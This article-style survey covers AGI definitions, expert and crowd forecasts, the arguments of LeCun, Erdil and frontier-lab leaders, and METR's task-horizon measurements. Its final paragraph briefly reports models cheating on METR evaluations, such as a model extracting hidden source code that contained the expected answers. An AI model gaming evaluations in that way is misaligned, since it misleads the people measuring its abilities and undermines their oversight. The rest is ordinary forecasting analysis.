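# The time and research organisation needed to reach artificial general intelligence

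## Definitions, forecasts and kinds of research time

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, roughly the whole range of mental work that people do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies are openly trying to build it, and most experts who answer surveys expect somebody to succeed this century. They disagree about how much research remains, how long it will take, and what kind of organisation can do it. Published forecasts range from 2027 to the second half of the century, partly because people disagree about the technology, partly because they use "AGI" to mean different goals, and partly because "thirty years of research" can mean thirty calendar years or thirty years of one person's work.

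### What counts as AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who thought their field had grown too narrow, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. The computer Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess but could only play chess, and these scientists used "AGI" for the older goal of building a broadly capable machine. That goal had once included physical skill. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected machines that could both read Shakespeare and grease a car. Robots improved slowly, and the usual meaning of AGI narrowed to tasks a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

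OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI levels on which ChatGPT already counted as "emerging AGI", though they did not settle which tasks to test. The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the concept, arguing that different problems call for different abilities, which can interfere with each other.

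Forecasters need a more definite condition, one that people could check in a given year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a demanding one. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Much of the difficulty comes from including every such occupation, since a system that outclassed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants would still fail if it fell short in one small profession. A footnote in the same publication instead sets the target at top human performance on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, which raises the standard of skill but relaxes the coverage.

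Full automation of remote work is a somewhat easier target, because it excludes jobs that must be done in person. In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from about 2023, Habryka, Cotra and colleagues asked when AI systems could replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Daniel Kokotajlo, then an OpenAI researcher, gave a median of 4 years (about 2027). Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave 13 years (about 2036), and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch gave 40 (about 2063). Their forecasts differed this much even though all three used the same definition and had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject.

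The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo now works with, uses much narrower targets. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, say an AGI company has an "automated coder" when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place the more demanding "superhuman AI researcher" milestone roughly where a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Neither milestone requires competence in medicine or law. The group cares about them because a system that can do AI research might quickly produce AI with the remaining abilities, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

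No company faces the choice that defines these milestones, so outsiders have to infer what a company would choose from other evidence. The group first used the task horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) called this method serviceable but very weak, because nobody knows which task horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

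Forecast dates depend heavily on the choice of target. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028, while that same spring the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put AGI, defined far more broadly, at 2050. The two forecasts are compatible if automated programming leaves decades of work on everything else. The AI Futures forecasters do not assume this, so their gap with the experts is partly about definitions and partly about what happens after the first milestone.

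### The forecasts

Besides the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, two sources come up often. AI Impacts, a research group, has since 2016 surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, and the Hungarian outlet Portfolio covered them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Metaculus is a public website where anyone can forecast, and the July 2026 figures below come from its own list of questions.

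| Source | Date of answers | Who answered | What has to happen | Median year | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost | 2050 | Assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
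| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | People with a record of accurate forecasts | The same | 2047 | The same |
| AI Impacts, by task | December 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers in all | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Year in which the chance reaches 50% |
| AI Impacts, by occupation | December 2024 | The same survey | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2098 | Year in which the chance reaches 50% |
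| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | One system passes a short list of tests | August 2028 | Self-selected forecasters |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | One system passes a harder list, which includes robotics | October 2032 | Self-selected forecasters |

The 2050 figure is the midpoint only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that condition an 80% chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 40%. The same experts put 75% of the conditional probability before 2065, or about 60% overall, so the overall chance reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065. These overall figures are rough because medians taken across a group do not multiply exactly. If the condition holds, the experts see a 25% chance by 2039.

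The panellists were also predicting their colleagues' verdict, which differs a little from stating their own beliefs. Readers had already raised a related problem with how *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute post that launched the panel, presented an earlier question of this type, and the institute revised both the post and the underlying report. The panel is large for the field. At launch, the institute reported over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

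AI Impacts' two dates are harder to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply ought to be able to do every occupation, yet the surveyed researchers put the second event 56 years after the first. AI Impacts says the reason for the large gap is unclear, though differences in definition and wording may account for part of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that its researchers drafted largely with language models, estimates that framing can shift forecasts by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays fixed. The difference between 2042 and 2050 is therefore too small to rely on.

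The trend in forecasts is better evidence than any single predicted year. AI Impacts' median for the every-task milestone was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round, a shift of nineteen years earlier over eight years. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* warns that the same person often defines AGI differently from one forecast to the next, so individuals' forecasts need to be read with more care.

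Forecasts also depend on who answers. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 addresses and heard back from about 10%. It thinks that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues where the survey finds its names. Their under-representation probably makes the survey's dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found the academics more sceptical of explosive progress than those inside the companies. Metaculus leans towards earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers charity, notes that Metaculus forecasters seem unusually interested in AI. The review also finds the site's definition of AGI too strict in one way, because the robotics requirement could hold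 the date back after AI has learned to do remote jobs, and too loose in another, because a system could pass all the tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs or help automate science.

The expert panel may underestimate short-term progress. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest task horizon of any model, at 80% success, would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The evaluation organisation METR had already posted a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. But METR measured software tasks, while the institute's definition of AGI requires mastery of every desk profession, so this result does not directly show that the panel's forecast for 2050 is also too cautious.

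Newer forecasts mostly put AGI earlier. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years, with AGI defined only as the level of a well-trained person across a broad range of intellectual tasks. More than half also said that a fundamental breakthrough was still necessary, so at least some of them must expect the breakthrough soon. The sample is small, but these answers are a reason not to assume that AGI is decades away just because an idea is missing. In November the AI Futures forecasters all came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows the work, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of that somewhat below one half in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

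### Calendar time, effort and compute

Forecast dates refer to calendar time, but arguments about how to organise research are usually about effort or equipment. Converting between the three takes some care.

Parallel work can be done by different people at once, while serial work has steps that must wait for earlier ones. Painting a five-room flat involves both. Each room needs two coats, each coat takes one painter half a day, and the first coat must dry overnight. The rooms can be painted in parallel, but the two coats are serial. One painter needs five days. Five painters, one to a room, can apply the first coat in one morning and the second the next morning. The total effort is still five painter-days, but the job ends on the second day instead of the fifth. Fifty painters would hardly be faster, because the paint still has to dry. Hiring a sixth painter would not help if the five had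 only two ladders to share.

Effort in AI research is measured in researcher-years, each equal to one researcher working for one year. Research also requires compute, the computing power that laboratories use to train models, run experiments and serve users. Some steps must wait for earlier ones, however many researchers are available. For example, a training run may take months and its result may determine what to try next, or an idea may be impossible to conceive until someone has had an earlier one.

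An estimate of effort therefore does not give a date on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI still needs 100,000 researcher-years of work. Ten thousand researchers could do that in ten years. But if the work includes fifteen year-long steps, each dependent on the one before, it will take at least fifteen years, and hiring another ten thousand people will not change that unless they find a way to shorten or skip a step. Much of the dispute over whether to fund more teams is about how long these sequential steps will take in total, and whether separate teams can search for the next step at the same time.

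The distinction also applies to AI systems that help with research. Lifland and colleagues treat a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress as a much larger effect than making a company's employees 1.7 times as productive. More productive employees do not make experiments run faster or add computing hardware.

Some forecasters base their AGI timelines mainly on compute. In the dialogue about remote work, Cotra and Kokotajlo began from models that estimate how much compute AGI requires and when somebody will have that much, treating better algorithms as a reduction in the amount required. Habryka and colleagues also recorded why the supply of compute might not grow smoothly. For a few years companies could buy more of the chips already available, but further growth would then require the semiconductor industry to expand faster, which money alone probably cannot bring about quickly. Erdil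 gave even odds that a compute-based model captured all or most of what mattered. If it did not, he saw no other clear path to AGI and fell back on much longer timescales. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three, allowed that the bottleneck over the following five years might be tedious engineering and a lack of conviction at the laboratories, which are organisational limits that compute models largely leave out.

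### Who does the research

Organisations differ most in their funding horizon, the time they can work before funders demand results.

- Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, live on customers' payments and on money from investors or a parent company, and competition pushes them to show a better model every few months.
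- Research-first start-ups, which the press calls "neolabs", spend investors' money on research before they have a product, and need something persuasive to show by the next funding round, often within a year or two.
- University groups depend on salaries from their institutions and on grants that commonly last three to five years, although students and junior staff need publications well before a grant ends.
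- Public agencies spend what legislatures vote them, often year by year, and many pass it on to outside researchers through programmes that last several years; Sarma and colleagues name the National Science Foundation and the defence and intelligence research agencies DARPA and IARPA among the American funders.

People who expect AGI disagree about which of these should lead. Some think it still requires several new ideas, which will take many independent teams decades to find. Others expect a few frontier laboratories to finish within years by scaling (using more compute and data with largely the same method) and by handing more of the research to AI systems. Backers of small research-first companies believe that the large laboratories have committed to one approach, and that a small group without customers to serve is more likely to find a better one. Advocates of a large public programme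 argue that private funders are too impatient and secretive for the remaining research, and that governments should pay for it and share the results.

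## The case for decades of research by many teams

People who expect AGI to need decades of research usually begin with what current systems cannot do. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Current methods lack several abilities that human-level intelligence requires.
2. Scaling will not supply those abilities, so somebody must find a new idea for each.
3. New ideas in AI take years to mature.
4. They arise in many places and build on one another.
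5. The remaining work is therefore long, and no single laboratory will finish it.

The best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, served as Meta's chief AI scientist, and left in late 2025 to found the start-up AMI Labs. Few researchers accept the whole argument, though. LeCun defends the premises but no longer gives a date, and many academics agree that ideas are missing but don't say how long it will take to find them. The forecaster Ege Erdil expects a wait of about two decades, but for economic reasons that don't depend on missing ideas.

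### What current systems lack

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, learn by predicting the next word of a text. Several words are usually possible, but the vocabulary is finite, so a model can give each word a probability. Video has no comparable list of possible next frames. According to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation between LeCun and a Google executive, nobody knows how to compute a probability for every possible next frame, and a model that tries to predict each pixel has to guess at details that the earlier frames don't determine.

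LeCun's remedy is a network that learns for itself which details to leave out of its predictions, much as the ideal gas law gives the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without tracking each molecule. But the network can learn to leave out everything. If it describes every scene identically, its predictions are always right but useless. Researchers call this failure "collapse", and much of the technical work goes into preventing it.

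A system with good descriptions of this kind could then learn a "world model", which predicts what happens next from the present state and an imagined action. Finally, given a goal, the system would plan by searching through possible actions and using the world model to predict their results, and could handle situations it had never met in training. LeCun says that a pure LLM produces one word after another without any such search. He acknowledges that newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, but he considers this a primitive form of search and thinks the search should be over abstract descriptions instead of words.

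He also argues from the quantity of data. At a summit in India in February 2026, covered in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he estimated all public text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes. A child takes in roughly that much through the eyes in four years, and users upload as much to YouTube in half an hour. Text therefore contains little of the available information, but the comparison does not show that a system needs the rest to do desk work, which is all that most forecasters' definitions of AGI cover.

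LeCun's examples have the same limitation. At Davos in January 2026, he pointed out that AI systems could pass the bar exam and write code, while nobody had a domestic robot or a fully self-driving car (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). That is good evidence of a gap in physical understanding, but a gap in purely intellectual work is harder to establish. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun described current AI as replaying knowledge that people have accumulated, but conceded that mathematics and software development were exceptions (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

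Other researchers' lists of missing abilities overlap with his. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, named learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. According to The Decoder's summary, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, found shortcomings in long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular events, causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world.

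They agree much less about the remedy. LeCun wants systems to learn mainly from video. The embodied AI chapter of the AAAI panel's report (2025) argues that an agent cannot learn how to act by passively watching video, and has to try things in a real or simulated world. Others want to combine neural networks with symbolic methods (explicit rules and logic). This disagreement is a reason to fund several approaches, since nobody knows which will work. But it also weakens the claim that each missing ability needs its own new idea, because every camp thinks some of the others' ideas are unnecessary.

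### How long ideas take, and where they come from

LeCun says that a new idea can take "five, ten, twenty, thirty years" to change an industry, and gives deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, as his example. His own work on the convolutional network, a design for recognising images, fits that range. He developed it in the late 1980s, as Dina (2026) recounts in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, and it became the standard method only around 2013. He had also worked on predicting video for at least ten years before language models succeeded, and considers this much harder than predicting text.

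The same conversation also describes advances that took much less time. Within eighteen months of the first papers on deep learning for speech recognition, almost every mobile speech system used a neural network. In about 2015, researchers in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal highlighted attention, a way for a network to give more weight to the most relevant data. Two years later, Google researchers used it to build the transformer, the design underlying today's LLMs.

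The 25-year delay was probably due in part to limited hardware and data. Computers in the 1990s were too slow, and image collections too small, to show what convolutional networks could do. Today, compute is abundant and industry is eager to try good ideas. Such an idea might still take decades to think of, but in the cases LeCun describes, the time from a working demonstration to wide use has already shrunk to a year or two.

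LeCun argues that ideas come from many places, and the history of the field supports him. Attention was developed at a university and the transformer at a company, and both built on earlier work elsewhere. He imagines a doctoral student at an obscure university who has a good idea but no money to test it at scale. If the student publishes, someone with the money can test it. Publication also exposes mistakes. LeCun has seen ideas move up the hierarchy of industrial laboratories, looking better at each level, because nobody outside could challenge them. He therefore rejects the idea that ten people working in secret could produce AGI within a few years, and thinks a problem this hard needs the whole scientific community.

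The case for many teams is stronger for discovering the necessary ideas than for combining them into a final system. One company could plausibly build that system with ideas it did not originate, since a large laboratory can read what others publish and employ many teams of its own. According to LeCun, Google alone contributed the transformer, the influential language model BERT, and important methods for training game-playing systems.

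Whether the premises add up to decades depends heavily on the order in which the ideas must come. Suppose, purely for illustration, that four ideas are missing and that a single team needs between 5 and 30 years to make one of them work, with every duration in that range equally likely. Several teams can also attempt the same idea, in which case only the first success counts. The average waits are then:

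| | One team per idea | Four independent teams per idea |
|---|---|---|
| One idea | 17.5 years | 10 years |
| Four ideas, pursued side by side | 25 years | about 15 years |
| Four ideas, each waiting for the one before | 70 years | 40 years |

Extra teams help in every row, but only if they are independent, since teams that share a mistaken assumption will all fail together. At Davos, LeCun complained that Silicon Valley companies were "all digging the same trench". If he is right, a hundred well-funded laboratories might count as only a few attempts.

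The table also shows that the wait would last many decades only if the ideas had to come one after another. LeCun's programme is partly sequential, because planning needs a world model and a world model needs good abstract descriptions. But there is no obvious reason for continual learning and long-term memory to wait for video prediction. For ideas that researchers have pursued since the early 2010s, more than a decade of the wait has already passed.

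### LeCun's dates

LeCun's forecasts have become shorter and then vaguer. DailyAI's *Meta’s AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent* (2023) reports that in December 2023 he wrote that human-level AI was "clearly not in the next 5 years", and that he expected AI at the level of a cat or a dog to come first. That forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it is still untested. On another occasion while at Meta, he said "years to decades". Digital Watch's *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns* reports his estimate as many years, if not a full decade.

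In 2026 he has mostly avoided giving numbers. In February he said that AGI was still years away. In June he said in Paris that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year", borrowing a phrase that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses for powerful AI. In Seoul in October he said that AI develops gradually across many fields. That view rules out a sudden leap to superhuman ability, but AGI could still arrive soon. He told Manyika that he had no doubt machines would eventually match people in every domain, but that "a few conceptual breakthroughs" would have to come first.

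He has been much firmer about the method. At Davos he said that training LLMs would never lead to human-level intelligence, and in an April lecture, reported by Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet on them "complete BS". Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports a milder remark from June, that better language models could be one path, though a slow one. A remark made on stage is weak evidence, but whether that path is slow or impossible makes a large difference to a forecast.

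LeCun's timeline is therefore closer to those of some laboratory leaders than his language suggests. Hassabis also thinks current systems fall well short, expects to need "one or two more breakthroughs", and puts AGI five to ten years away. LeCun's estimate of up to a decade, if he still holds it, points to the mid-2030s, well before the 2050 median of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. His target is also more demanding than theirs in one respect, because it includes the physical competence of an animal. He dislikes the term "AGI" because he considers human intelligence itself specialised.

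### Brooks and Marcus

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a member of the AAAI panel, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them publicly every New Year since. He expected no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and no robot with a six-year-old's understanding of other people in his lifetime. Brooks thinks that observers go wrong by judging machines as they would judge a person. Someone who can describe a photograph can usually also say whether the scene is dangerous or what will happen next, so people assume that a machine that describes it well can too. He adds that putting a technology into use takes far longer than demonstrating it. Both points are useful correctives to excitement about a demonstration, but his longest dates concern robots, and a company could automate most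 office work without such robots.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for many years that neural networks alone will not reason reliably and that researchers will have to combine them with symbolic methods. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029. He proposed five tests, including understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a long program without bugs from a plain description, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into formal ones. The programming and proof tests fall in the two fields that LeCun now exempts from his criticism, while the cooking test remains the kind of problem that Brooks describes. Even if Marcus wins on all five tests, AGI could still arrive in 2031, so his bet is more an argument against the shortest forecasts than a case for several decades.

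### What the AAAI survey asked

People who doubt that scaling will suffice often cite the survey that the AAAI conducted alongside its panel and published in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely.

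The question did not mention a date, the number of missing ideas or who was likely to find them. Researchers who expected one decisive paper the following year would have given the same answer as those who expected a century of work. The Cybernews poll suggests that some researchers expect the missing breakthrough soon.

The phrase "current approaches" is also ambiguous. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when companies were introducing reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Some respondents may have counted these models as more scaling and others as a new idea, so later progress with them neither confirms nor refutes the majority's view.

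The percentage is probably based on fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% took the questions about reasoning, and 31% took those about embodied AI. Researchers with strong opinions about AGI may have been more likely to answer the questions about it. The sample also did not consist mainly of people trying to build AGI. When asked about priorities, 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

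Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. This view is close to Marcus's and far from the practice of the frontier laboratories. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing* quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, as saying that the industry's huge investments in scaling were misplaced because no comparable effort to understand the systems accompanied them.

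The panel was more cautious than some of its coverage. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the verdict in its headline to a panel of hundreds, but the panel had 24 members and the hundreds were survey respondents. In their chapter on reasoning, the panellists listed as an open question whether AGI would require breakthroughs beyond both LLMs and symbolic methods. The survey is good evidence that academic researchers in early 2025 doubted that scaling would be enough, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of how many years AGI will take.

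### Erdil's economic case

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) uses a different argument to reach a long forecast. In April 2025, Erdil gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, and a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. He had revised his median date from about 2063, in the dialogue on remote work, to about 2045.

Erdil first estimates how much an AI industry capable of all remote work would earn. Labour receives about 60% of American national income, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, which comes to some $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the same proportion everywhere would give $30 trillion. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because poorer countries have fewer such jobs. He then uses the revenue of Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, to measure how fast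 the industry is approaching that sum. If the revenue continued to grow at a constant percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

Erdil expects Nvidia's revenue growth to slow. Its annualised revenue had risen by a steady $20 billion each quarter since early 2023, so its percentage growth had been falling. At that pace, revenue would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion, which he considers far too pessimistic. He prefers a path between this linear growth and constant percentage growth, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. If the first doubling takes a year, each later one takes 1.43 times as long as the one before, and seven doublings take 26 years instead of the seven they would take at a constant rate.

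Erdil uses the internet as a precedent. By his figures, the revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, and has since doubled at most twice more after inflation. One industry is weak evidence for a particular rate of slowing, but Erdil says his conclusion does not depend on the exact figure, since almost any substantial slowdown turns eight years into decades. He says he would be surprised if the AI industry's revenue kept doubling every year or faster for eight years, and that this would count against his view.

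The other half of the case concerns compute. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that AI agents had begun to do. Erdil infers that the advantage shrinks as machines take on tasks that evolution equipped people to do well, and that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains it replaces. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second. Erdil estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵, so the chips had roughly one two-thousandth of humanity's combined brainpower. If the price of computing keeps falling at its present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on it, in 20 years the chips would have about ten times humanity's combined brainpower. He concedes that nobody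 knows whether AI software will use computing power more or less efficiently than a brain, and the date depends heavily on the answer.

He also has to explain why AI will not speed up its own development long before it can do everything else. He thinks research is as hard to automate as other remote work, and that experiments would still need compute and data. He calls these arguments "not very strong", and gives a chance of about 10% that software progress accelerates tenfold for at least a few months within the decade without much growth in compute.

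Critics of the essay mainly disputed its assumption that AI would spread evenly through the economy. Companies can already pay to run models more than ten times faster than normal. If speed is valuable, they will use scarce computing power first where speed matters most, including in AI research, and the resulting systems could be far better than human workers by the time anyone automates the remaining office jobs. One critic put the chance of automating all remote work within ten years at 65–70%, about twice Erdil's figure.

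Erdil also observed that AI earned only about $10,000 a year for each high-end chip, roughly the world's average output per person, and that this had not risen since ChatGPT appeared. Critics objected that competition keeps revenue close to the price of computing, so revenue is a poor measure of how productive the systems are. This objection seems right. It weakens one piece of Erdil's evidence but does not affect his argument about slowing growth.

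The main constraints in Erdil's forecast are chips, data and the pace of investment, so the forecast offers little support for funding many independent research teams, which would compete for the same chips.

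## The case that a few frontier laboratories will get there within years

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic think they will build AGI within a few years by improving their current methods with each release. At Davos in January 2026, Kahn reported, Dario Amodei predicted that AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the world is already moving past AGI towards "superintelligence". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a little more reserved that spring, saying he expected AGI "within the next couple years" (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*).

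Brockman expects a fairly modest AGI, one that is still uneven but good enough at almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Nobody can derive a date from his estimate that the work is "70 to 80%" done, because the rest may contain the hardest problems.

OpenAI has also set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Companies choose targets partly to organise their staff and attract money, so a target is weaker evidence than a forecast. An automated researcher could speed up the rest of the work towards AGI, though it would not be AGI itself.

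### The working cycle

The laboratories' confidence comes largely from the way they work. A laboratory first trains a base model to predict text, which is called pre-training, then trains it further on tasks and conversations until people will pay to use it. The laboratory uses money from customers and investors to buy more compute. Some of that compute serves customers, and researchers use the rest to test changes to the method, usually on small models first. The changes that work go into the next large model, which the company then sells. OpenAI repeated this cycle quickly enough to go from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6.2 by November 2026.

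Brockman says that each round of development makes the next one easier. A base model with better pre-training makes fewer mistakes when it later learns by trial and error, so that stage goes faster. He said one pre-training run, code-named Spud, was the product of about two years of research. The cycle also forces companies to choose between projects. OpenAI pulled back from Sora, its video generator, because it needed a separate line of development and Brockman thought two lines would be very hard to sustain with limited compute. Researchers now also use the models to help build their successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September.

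Defenders of this way of working think it removes most of the delays that LeCun describes. A researcher at a frontier laboratory can try a good idea on a large model, learn fairly soon whether it works, and see it in a product at the next release, whereas LeCun's imagined doctoral student has to publish the idea and hope that somebody with compute notices it. Competition also discourages delay, because the lead among frontier models changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and a laboratory that was slow to use a good idea risked losing customers to a rival.

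The argument also assumes that a company does not need a separate research programme for every missing ability, because one better base model improves many abilities together. The long series of breakthroughs LeCun describes would then be unnecessary if the remaining abilities come this way. But if some need a different design, the cycle could repeat many times without producing them.

### Hassabis's estimates

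Demis Hassabis used to hold a position between those of these executives and LeCun. In January 2026 he gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade, though not through models built exactly like the current ones. He has since moved most of the way towards OpenAI's dates. Tom's Guide reported the shift in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, as did 澎湃新闻 in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

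| Date of statement | Estimate | Years implied | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 | Kahn |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | 2030 or earlier | Tom's Guide |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | 2029–2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 | Both |

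In nine months, Hassabis moved the latest date in his AGI forecast more than six years earlier without choosing an easier goal. According to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), his test for AGI is whether a system could reach Einstein's 1905 discoveries from what people knew in 1901. His list of abilities that AI still lacked changed little between January and April. Tom's Guide attributes part of his new confidence to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

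His estimates deserve some weight because he is well informed and was until recently the most cautious of the laboratory leaders quoted here. In August he stopped managing Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. But he has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the technology seriously. A forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction probably should have revised further the first time, or is following opinion in the field.

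### The measured pace

Epoch combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models that did not all take the same tests. It found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives newer figures of 14 points a year since late 2024 from Epoch, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. These figures cover different periods and are too close together to establish a further acceleration.

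A point on the index has no obvious meaning by itself. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, repeats a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the task horizon at 80% success. A gain of fifteen points a year would then mean one doubling every four months. Analysts derived the rule from models that METR had tested, so its agreement with METR's results is not independent confirmation.

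METR's task horizon is easier to picture. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a range of software and research tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's results. The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's task horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

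GPT-5 shows how far this is from dependable work. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, lists METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a β of about 0.8, and on the same curve GPT-5 would reach 99% only on tasks of about half a minute. The curve is unreliable that far from its midpoint, but it helps explain why a model with a task horizon of hours still needs supervision.

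The series runs from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026. That is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four to five months. Ziegler and colleagues had originally found a doubling every seven months since 2019.

METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. It can place a model on the curve only if the model fails some tasks, and the best models were failing fewer and fewer. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the set, so METR could hardly put an upper limit on its ability. The human times are also uncertain. METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. When METR revised its tasks that January, GPT-5's task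 horizon rose to 3 hours 34 minutes without any change to the model. Models also cheat, and in June the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR (2026) treated attempts such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

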